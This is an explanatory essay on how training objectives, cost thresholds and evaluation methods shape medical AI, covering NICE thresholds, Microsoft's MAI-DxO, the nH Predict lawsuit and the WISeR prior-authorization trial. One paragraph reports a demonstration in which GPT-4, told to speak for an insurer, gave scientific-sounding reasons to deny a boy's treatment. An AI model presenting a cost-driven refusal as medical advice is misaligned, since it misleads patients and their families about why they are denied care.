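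The analyst's mistake was to leave out whatever distinguishes the two groups, perhaps a gene or a scan result. The formula allows the analyst to include it. hesim's *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, a guide to software for such studies, explains how to run one for subgroups or even individuals, so the best treatment can differ from patient to patient.

Adding the missing variable doesn't help the other 80%, though. Each of them would gain 18 days, but the method is designed to refuse them because the same £12,000 can do more for somebody else. They can object only to the threshold, or to having one at all, whereas patients in the first group can complain of an error.

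The £6,600 also depends on who actually gets the treatment. If it is free at the point of use, patients with a small gain still have a reason to ask for it, so a test that identifies them saves nothing unless the service acts on the result. And no test is perfect. One that correctly classified 90% of each group would leave

$$0.2 \times 0.9 \times 33{,}000 - 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}500 = 5{,}100$$

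pounds per patient, still far better than refusing everyone.

### What it is worth to know the patient

Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, turned this comparison into a general measure, the *expected value of individualised care*:

$$\text{EVIC} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max_t\, \text{NMB}_i(t)\Big] - \max_t\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[\text{NMB}_i(t)\big]$$

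To calculate the first term, we choose the best option $t$ for each patient $i$ and then average over patients. For the second, we average over patients first and then choose one option for everyone. In the example, the first term is £6,600. The second is zero because the best uniform policy is to treat nobody.

Basu and Meltzer considered patients who want different things. Suppose an operation extends life from 10 years to 11 but leaves a permanent side effect. Half of patients hardly mind the side effect and rate life with it at 0.95, so they gain 0.45 QALYs. The other half rate it at 0.85 and lose 0.65. The operation loses 0.1 QALYs on average, so a uniform policy would offer it to no one. Asking each patient and operating only on those who would benefit would gain an average of 0.225 QALYs per person, worth £6,750 at the same threshold if the cost of the operation is ignored. Asking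 costs almost nothing, but hospital records seldom contain the answer, so a system trained on them can't learn it.

Patients also differ in risk, which a predictive model can estimate. Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2015) define the value of individualised care as the gain over a rule that treats all patients or none, and Olchanski and colleagues later used risk models to calculate an ICER for each level of risk. As an illustration, let a drug cost £1,000, prevent a quarter of strokes, and save 4 QALYs for each stroke prevented. For a patient whose risk of stroke is $p$,

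$$\text{ICER} = \frac{1{,}000}{p \times 0.25 \times 4} = \frac{1{,}000}{p}$$

At the average risk of 4%, the ICER is £25,000 per QALY, and everyone gets the drug. The ICER is £10,000 for a patient with a 10% risk and £100,000 for a patient with a 1% risk. These figures are accurate only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. A model trained with heavy class weights would overstate the risk and make the drug look much cheaper per QALY than it is.

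*The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* applied the measure to glaucoma treatment and concluded that it is most informative when it is close to zero. The formula assumes perfect knowledge of every patient, so it gives an upper limit. If that limit is near zero, a subgroup policy isn't worth developing. A high value is harder to interpret, because patients may differ in ways nobody can know before treatment.

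The measure also limits what a health service should spend on finding the patients who would benefit, which again puts rare patients at a disadvantage. If only 1 patient in 2,000 gains the 1.5 QALYs and the others gain nothing, finding that patient is worth £33,000, or £16.50 per person tested. A genetic test would cost far more than that per person, so doctors would first have to narrow the search to patients with some reason for suspicion.

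### Should a QALY cost more when the disease is rare?

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS). For two decades, an ICER below £20,000 was normally acceptable. Between £20,000 and £30,000, other factors such as uncertainty and innovation also counted, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026). In April 2026, NICE raised the range to £25,000–£35,000 for both new appraisals and those already under way (NICE, 2026). It expects the change to lead it to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. The treatment in the example would still fail by £100 per patient at the upper limit.

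For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, which it justifies by the difficulty of developing medicines and collecting evidence for very small groups of patients. NICE can also accept higher prices for some cures and for treatments that reduce serious health inequalities.

One argument against paying more to treat ultra-rare diseases is that the NHS has a fixed budget. If it can gain a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, then spending £300,000 to gain one for a patient with an ultra-rare disease means other patients lose ten. Those patients may be just as ill, but they are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are. A higher threshold may also help the manufacturer more than the patient, because a company that knows the limit can raise its price to meet it.

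The argument for paying more for rare-disease treatments is that a single threshold disadvantages people whose disease few others have. To recover £300 million in development costs, a company must charge £30,000 per patient if there are 10,000 patients, but £1 million if there are 300. Two people could be equally ill and benefit equally from treatment, but only the one with the more common disease would get it.

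Both arguments have merit, but they disagree about whether rarity itself matters or only the things that often come with it, such as severe illness and a lack of alternatives. Some patients with common diseases are also severely ill and have no alternative, and a threshold that depends on rarity doesn't help them. Extra weight for severity seems easier to defend than extra weight for rarity, though it wouldn't solve the problem of spreading development costs over 300 people.

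The standard range, like the special one, is not purely scientific. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links the rise to trade negotiations. The occamresearch newsletter *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* objects that the change did not come from an evidence-led review of what the NHS would have to give up. Pharmaphorum's *A step forward, but not the finish line* welcomes the rise but calls for real improvements for people with rare conditions.

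A treatment recommender with $\lambda$ fixed at £30,000 would not recommend any medicine that NICE funds under the ultra-rare threshold. Developers could give each disease its own $\lambda$, but the higher value would apply only after diagnosis.

### A constraint, a weight or a hidden target

Cost can enter a system's objective openly in two ways. As a *constraint*, it limits what the system may spend while it maximises health:

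$$\max \sum_i Q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i C_i \le B$$

where $B$ is the budget. As a *weighted goal*, it is subtracted from the value of the health gained:

$$\max \sum_i \big(\lambda\, Q_i - C_i\big)$$

A budget constraint and a weighted goal lead to the same choices if $\lambda$ equals the cost of the last QALY that the budget can buy. Otherwise their choices can differ a good deal. While money is left, a system with a budget constraint gains nothing by withholding a useful treatment, but a system with a weighted goal still withholds any treatment whose benefit is worth less than its price.

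In both cases people can see the budget or the exchange rate and argue about it. Cost is a *hidden target* when a system's output is presented as a measure of the patient's medical needs, but the training label or somebody's pay depends on spending. The care-management software that used cost as a label for need had this fault by accident. A doctor can't correct for a hidden target, because the score doesn't show how much of it reflects medical need and how much reflects cost.

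Instructions alone can lead a language model to argue against treating a patient. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a demonstration by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who gave GPT-4 the case of a short boy with low growth hormone. The model recommended treatment when instructed to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave scientific reasons for refusing it when instructed to answer as an insurer's representative. A parent who read only the refusal would see a medical argument and would not know that the model had been told to answer for an insurer.

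### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Microsoft's MAI-DxO explicitly takes cost into account. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tests it on cases that begin with a short description of a patient. The system can ask questions and order tests, each of which adds to an estimated bill, until it commits to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO has the underlying language model act as a panel of doctors with different roles, one of which is to watch the cost, without retraining the model.

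| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The cheaper setting cut costs by 69% with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that many of the tests o3 ordered on its own contributed little to the diagnosis. The same method raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

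Moving from the cheaper setting to the most accurate one costs $4,787 more per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $85,500 per extra diagnosis. That could be excellent value for a curable infection and poor value for a disease with no treatment, but a measure of accuracy gives both diagnoses equal weight. A spending limit probably also does the most harm to patients whose disease only an expensive test can reveal, as is the case for many rare genetic diseases.

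The cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Experienced physicians solved only about a fifth of them, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI tools. Every patient had a disease remarkable enough to publish. The test therefore couldn't show how much MAI-DxO would spend on people with nothing seriously wrong, who are much of an ordinary clinic's caseload and for whom restraint in testing matters most. The results also date from 2025, and o3 has had several successors since, so it is uncertain how much MAI-DxO would save with current models.

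Test costs and accuracy also leave out what happens after the diagnosis. In a third model, of tooth decay in Germany, Gomez Rossi and colleagues found that AI support kept teeth in place longer (62.4 years against 60.9) at a lower cost. When they assumed that dentists would treat the detected decay invasively, better detection instead led to earlier tooth loss and higher costs.

### Predicted length of care

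The dispute over nH Predict concerns older Americans in Medicare Advantage plans who need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Through these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, reviews whether the plans should pay for post-hospital care. Its nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care each patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers.

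In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off coverage. One patient, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it.

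If that target applied to each patient, a 20-day prediction would leave a margin of less than five hours. If it applied to a coordinator's average, the coordinator would have to offset every long stay with shorter ones. Either way, an accurate prediction of the average stay would become a limit for patients who recover more slowly than average. The prediction may also reflect earlier limits, since a database records a stay the same way whether it ended because the insurer stopped paying or because the patient recovered.

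UnitedHealth denies the central claim. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe nH Predict as a support tool for planning care. They write that care coordinators can approve coverage but can't deny it, and that a physician reviews every case that might end in a denial.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. These concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, a magistrate judge postponed deciding whether the tool determined coverage. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about the tool's development goals and the savings it expected from buying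 naviHealth, but not the source code, rules or data. The families may therefore learn what the company wanted from nH Predict, but not exactly what the tool was trained to minimise.

The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The new reviewers and the new tool were introduced together, so either could have caused the increase.

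The "90% error rate" that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, the reversals cover 0.18% of all denials (0.2% × 90%). The denials that nobody appealed might have been upheld or reversed, so the true error rate could be almost anything.

Federal inspectors have since published firmer numbers in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, so at least 17% of all denials were reversed. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews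 and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, 97% of naviHealth's denials were reversed. The inspectors conclude that some patients were at first refused care they needed. Their figures cover admission, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about ending care early, and their summary doesn't mention nH Predict.

Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families had until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. At a hearing on 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer, gave the families' experts until 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.

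### Contractors paid from averted spending

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval before treatment. Since January 2026 it has required this for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Six private companies use AI to review the requests, and the Medicare agency pays them a percentage of the savings from denied claims. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports that the agency will penalise the companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

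Medicare does have waste to remove. The services cost it $12.3 billion in 2024, according to figures from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, accounted for 83% of that, and their average price per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. But this is mostly a pricing problem, and Medicare could lower the price without judging any individual patient.

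The payment rule works as an objective for the contractor, whatever its software was trained to do. If $s$ is the contractor's share of the savings, $C$ the cost of the service, $q$ the chance that a wrongful denial leads to a penalty and $F$ the size of that penalty, a wrongful denial earns

$$s\,C - q\,F$$

This formula leaves out the patient's QALYs, so only the penalty protects the patient. If the share were 10%, an invented figure, denying a $21,200 service would earn $2,120. If one wrongful denial in ten led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $21,200 to make such denials unprofitable. Patients who don't appeal lower $q$, which weakens the protection for everyone.

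Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any decision not to pay. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt this is enough because, they say, busy clinicians tend to defer to software. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests there were approved on the first attempt.

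The first measured results appeared in October 2026. Neprash and Barnett compared changes in the six states with changes elsewhere, using data from two years before the launch and six months after it. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the remaining services fell by 19.5%. The researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need approval, so WISeR probably caused the drop. They could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and a contractor earns the same in either case.

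Some of the drop may come from delay. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that within three months the Medicare agency had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans over problems that included slow responses and technical failures. Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* describes resolutions in Congress to overturn the trial, and National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off its funding. The approval requirement was still in force in November.

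Doctors can earn an exemption from review, which began in Washington state in July. To qualify, they must make at least 10 requests and have 90% approved, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). At the early Texas approval rate of 62%, a doctor with 10 requests would have about a 6% chance of qualifying, assuming that first decisions count and are independent. The rule also gives doctors a reason to avoid requests that might fail. A patient with an unusual condition, whose case fits the coverage criteria poorly, could then lose the treatment because the doctor never submits a request for a contractor or algorithm to review.

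## How can a wrong objective be found before use, and who should set the weights?

To find a wrong objective before patients depend on a clinical model, developers need tests that measure something other than the quantity the model was trained on. Testing on that same quantity can't show whether it was the right one to optimize. Similarly, a Medicare contractor that reported only its savings would look successful whether it had denied wasteful care or necessary care.

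### Withholding a disease from training

The CheXseen experiment hid six diseases from an X-ray model at once. In *Diagnosis by Composition*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid one at a time, which shows how much the result depends on the disease. They used 15,609 liver CT scans from one institution, covering six diseases. For each disease, they trained a separate model on only the scans that didn't show it, then tested whether that model could pick it out.

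One study compared two designs built on the same image network. One learned to match regions of a scan to the names of diseases. The other learned to recognize 40 visual findings, such as low density, and reported a disease where all the findings that define it appeared together. Radiologists can add a disease to the second design by listing its findings, without retraining the model.

| Withheld disease | AUC, disease names | AUC, findings | Cases found by the findings design at 95% specificity |
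|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 0.691 | 0.834 | 7% |
| Bile duct cancer within the liver | 0.828 | 0.932 | 58% |
| Metastasis | 0.765 | 0.846 | 29% |
| Haemangioma (benign) | 0.776 | 0.839 | 24% |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia (benign) | 0.532 | 0.801 | 20% |
| Cyst | 0.689 | 0.809 | 26% |

The findings design had the higher AUC for all six. But its average AUC of 0.84 would not have shown how poorly it detected hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. At a specificity of 95%, the design found only 7% of those cases, while another system in the comparison found 21% despite a lower AUC.

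A new disease would be harder, because radiologists had chosen the 40 findings to cover all six diseases, including whichever one was missing from training, and had taken each definition from published guidelines. Hou and colleagues also tested the model on scans from another institution of two rare diseases, liver abscess and hepatoblastoma (a childhood cancer), and reached AUCs of 0.890 and 0.829. The comparison scans in that test had no liver lesions, so the result doesn't show that the model could tell an abscess from a tumour.

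A badly designed test of this kind can reward the wrong answer. *MedFILIP* (2025) reports a test on COVID-19, a disease with no labels in the model's training data. In one version, the category "pneumonia" stood for COVID-19, so the model could pass by giving a new disease the name of the nearest old one. The other version used a written description of how COVID-19 looks on X-rays, which nobody had in December 2019.

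### Leaks between training and testing

Test scores can be misleading when the same patients appear in both the training and test data. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) describes a first run in which 77% of the test X-rays came from patients who also had images in the development data. A model that used only health records scored 0.930 on those patients and 0.322 on new ones, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to missed cases. Calling every new patient ill would have scored slightly higher than the model did on new patients, at 0.335.

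When a diagnostic program is tested on published cases of rare disease, the patient's own case report can already be in the data the program uses. Many such programs rely on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public resource that lists the findings for each disease and cites a source for each one. In *Observed, Curated, Reused*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) ran a simple ranking program on 991 published cases, before and after the ontology first cited each patient's report. The mean reciprocal rank of the correct disease rose from 0.26 to 0.84 when the report entered the ontology, and fell to 0.05 when the researchers deleted everything that cited the report.

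The fall to 0.05 overstates the problem, because the deletion also removed findings that other papers supported. When Ahmed and colleagues counted only the entries that no other publication supported, the effect was about half as large (0.37 instead of 0.79), which is still a big leak. A high score on published cases may therefore only show that the program can find the paper the patient came from, though a doctor should still use everything in the ontology for the next patient.

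### Net benefit

A test can also measure whether acting on a model's output would do more good than harm. *Net benefit* counts the ill patients a model finds and subtracts the false alarms, at an exchange rate set by the decision threshold $p_t$:

$$\text{NB} = \text{sensitivity}\times\pi \;-\; (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical study of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test. Of these men, 10% have high-grade cancer, and a second test detects it with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, so each needless biopsy subtracts a ninth of the value of finding one cancer. The second test then has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03,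 which is equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies.

| Threshold | Biopsy if the second test is positive | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A *decision curve* plots these values over a range of thresholds. Here the second test is worth using at thresholds of 10% and 20%, but a man worried enough about cancer to choose 5% does better to go straight to biopsy. The AUC can't show this. *Evaluation of performance measures* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve, among the essentials to report.

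Averaging net benefit over many diseases also hides the rare ones. For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, even a perfect test has a net benefit of only 0.0001, which would barely change the average. Net benefit also ignores severity. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), the formula gives every correctly identified case a value of 1, so a slow cancer counts as much as a fast one. Each disease, and each dangerous form of it, therefore needs its own net benefit curve.

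Net benefit is also no longer an independent check if developers train on it, because a good decision curve would then show mainly that training had worked. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proposes this kind of training.

Language models need a different scoring method because they can answer with any disease name. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) had seven physicians write free-form diagnoses for 360 medical dialogues. They scored each model by comparing its agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. This removes the fixed list but makes agreement the target, so a model that correctly named a rare disease would score lower if all seven physicians had missed it.

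### Running unseen beside normal care

In a *silent trial*, a finished model runs on live patient data, but clinicians don't see its output, so it can't affect care. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. A hospital in Singapore adapted the idea for a chatbot that advises on care around surgery. According to *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors could consult it only after making their own decisions.

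*DEPLOYR* (2023), a system for running models inside medical records, uses silent trials to find broken data links and test groups that developers chose with hindsight. The second fault matters a good deal for unlisted diseases. If developers tested a pneumonia model after removing patients who turned out to have something else, a silent trial would show what the model does with such patients, because a hospital can't remove them on the day they arrive. It would also show how many alarms a novelty detector raises in a normal week, before doctors have to respond to them.

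A silent trial can't show how a model's advice affects patients. A model can stay accurate after doctors start using it and still make patients worse off, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found in a study of *self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose a model predicts that a certain group won't survive intensive care. If doctors then stop offering these patients intensive care and they die, the prediction looks correct. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare them with similar patients, ideally chosen at random, whose doctors didn't follow the model.

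### Two measures for rare cases

Azhir and colleagues propose two measures that a hospital could recalculate whenever a model or its patients change. The *rare-case performance gap* is

$$\text{RCPG} = P_{\text{common}} - P_{\text{rare}}$$

where $P$ is a measure such as sensitivity or AUC. A model that finds 95% of common cases and 70% of rare ones has a gap of 25 points. If an update finds 72% and 70%, the gap shrinks to 2 points although nobody is better off, so a hospital has to look at both numbers as well as the difference. Pooling the rare diseases can also hide one that the model always misses, and an unseen disease isn't counted unless someone puts patients with it into the test.

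The *rare-case calibration error* compares the model's confidence with how often it is right:

$$\text{RCCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert P(\text{correct}\mid\text{rare},\ \text{confidence}) - \text{confidence}\rvert\,\big]$$

This should expose a model that is confidently wrong about rare diseases. But it would give a perfect score to a model that is 5% confident in its answers for rare cases and gets 5% of them right, even though that model misses nearly all of those cases.

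The measure has a deeper problem if "rare" refers to the patient's true disease. Suppose 100 patients have identical findings, and 90 of them have a common disease and 10 a rare one. The correct output for all 100 is the common disease with 90% confidence, which is the wrong diagnosis for the 10 patients with the rare disease. The measured error for those 10 is therefore 0.9, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. The measure works better if "rare" describes something visible beforehand, such as an unusual combination of findings. It also suits a test with a withheld disease, where a model with a closed label set is always wrong and the error is its average confidence in its wrong diagnoses.

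Azhir and colleagues suggest using a *rarity index* to decide which diseases deserve monitoring. The index is a clinical utility score divided by the disease's prevalence, with 100 as a possible cut-off. They don't specify the score's scale. If it ran from 0 to 1, a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 would reach the cut-off with a score of 0.01, so the index would exclude almost no rare diseases.

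### Sixty cases from 600,000 patients

Every test described so far needs patients who have the disease. Suppose a model finds all 60 cases in a test. The highest miss rate $m$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05$$

which gives $m \approx 4.9\%$. A perfect score on 60 cases therefore can't rule out that the model misses 1 patient in 20. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, finding those 60 cases takes about 600,000 patients. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss, from 3 million patients. A silent trial in a hospital that sees 100,000 patients a year would need six years just to reach the first 60.

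Disease registries collect such cases from many hospitals, but they contain only diagnosed patients. In the earlier Fabry example, doctors diagnosed 90% of textbook cases and 10% of unusual ones. If the two forms were equally common, textbook cases would make up 90% of a registry. A model that finds 95% of textbook cases and 20% of unusual ones would find 87.5% of the patients in the registry, but only 57.5% of all patients with the disease.

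An *enriched* test set, such as CheXNeXt's, has a far larger share of ill people than a clinic would see, so the share of alarms that are correct is higher than it would be in the clinic. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends correcting for this with weights. If developers test the 60 patients alongside 60 healthy people, each healthy person must count as about 10,000. The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single false alarm changes it by about 10,000 people. The test therefore needs many more healthy people and, above all, more people with common diseases that resemble the rare one.

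### Who should set the weights?

Even a perfect test does not settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found, or how much accuracy on common diseases a hospital should give up to improve accuracy on a rare one. Azhir and colleagues call the second choice political and ask who should decide that giant cell myocarditis, a rare and fast-moving inflammation of the heart, gets ten times the normal weight in training while another rare disease gets twice the normal weight.

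They propose that a panel of clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists set the weights. It would work like the committees that write treatment guidelines, recording its reasons and revising the weights as evidence changes. A referral centre for rare heart diseases might choose higher weights than a community hospital. Anyone who wanted to set a rare disease's weight near zero would have to justify it. Outsiders could see the panel's judgement and argue with it, whereas a weight that an engineer chose stays hidden in the code. But the panel would need more than four working years to spend an hour on each of the 8,553 disease profiles in Jiang's ranking program, and nobody can represent patients whose disease is still unknown.

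Others would let the treating clinician set the weights by adjusting a threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe a younger man with school-age children who badly wants to find any lethal cancer early, and an older man whose doctor doubts that early detection would help him, so no single threshold suits both. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, likewise treat the choice of threshold as a value judgment, and want every paper to state which trade-offs its model assumes. The drawback is that two identical patients may get different care because their doctors choose different thresholds. Adjusting the threshold also can't restore accuracy that the model lost in training.

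The argument for letting patients set the weights is that they suffer from both missed diseases and needless biopsies. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients as well as clinicians can have different thresholds, and *The continuous net benefit* offers a way to score a model across a population whose best thresholds vary. After talking with a doctor, patients can weigh a biopsy against a missed prostate cancer, but they can hardly make that judgment for a thousand rare diseases they have never heard of. They can still say how much testing they are willing to go through.

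A payer sees costs that the other three may overlook, since money a health service spends following up false alarms cannot be spent on other patients. A national payer can also apply one rule to everybody. However, a payer may profit from missed or refused care, as the American coverage disputes show, so the weight it sets should at least be public.

These proposals suit different decisions, so they can be partly combined. A panel could set the minimum performance for each group of diseases and a default threshold. Doctor and patient could then change that threshold for the individual patient. The payer could set a budget openly instead of adjusting the model's probabilities. This arrangement requires the model to output true probabilities, which is another reason to apply weights after training. The arrangement doesn't settle what happens when a patient wants a test that the budget doesn't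 cover.

### What regulators ask

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a clinical program only if the law treats it as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that analyses medical images is a device. Software that advises clinicians from other medical information can be exempt if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to interpret this exemption more broadly. The Act also exempts administrative software, including programs that predict future use of care from past insurance claims. The tool that used cost as a label for need would therefore probably not require FDA review.

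When the FDA reviews a device, it mainly considers the intended use. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, discuss IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina. It is approved to detect more than mild diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. It is not approved to look for other eye diseases, but a patient who has one can still receive a negative result. The FDA approved it after a large observational trial that measured its accuracy but could not show whether patients benefited.

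After approval, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Those reports are unlikely to include a missed disease that the product was never meant to find. Makers can also agree with the FDA in advance on how they will update a model.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds further requirements. According to Gitau's *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires documented data management, human oversight and monitoring after release, but it doesn't define good data for cases where experts disagree about the labels. These duties are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according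 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most diagnostic software should fall under the 2028 date. Until then, Europe's medical device rules require clinical evidence for a product's stated purpose and surveillance after sale.

Neither the FDA's device rules nor the AI Act requires developers to prove that they chose the right training objective. A maker in the United States has to show that a device fulfils its intended use, and a model with a poor target can do so if the maker words the intended use to match the target. The AI Act comes closer, because its annex on technical documentation requires developers to describe what a system is designed to optimise for and to justify the main design choices. Its article on data also requires them to state what they assume the data measure. A developer who trained a high-risk system with cost as the target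 would have to record the assumption that cost measures need. But this documentation is for authorities and official assessors, not doctors or patients, and the Act sets no standard for how much a missed rare disease should count.
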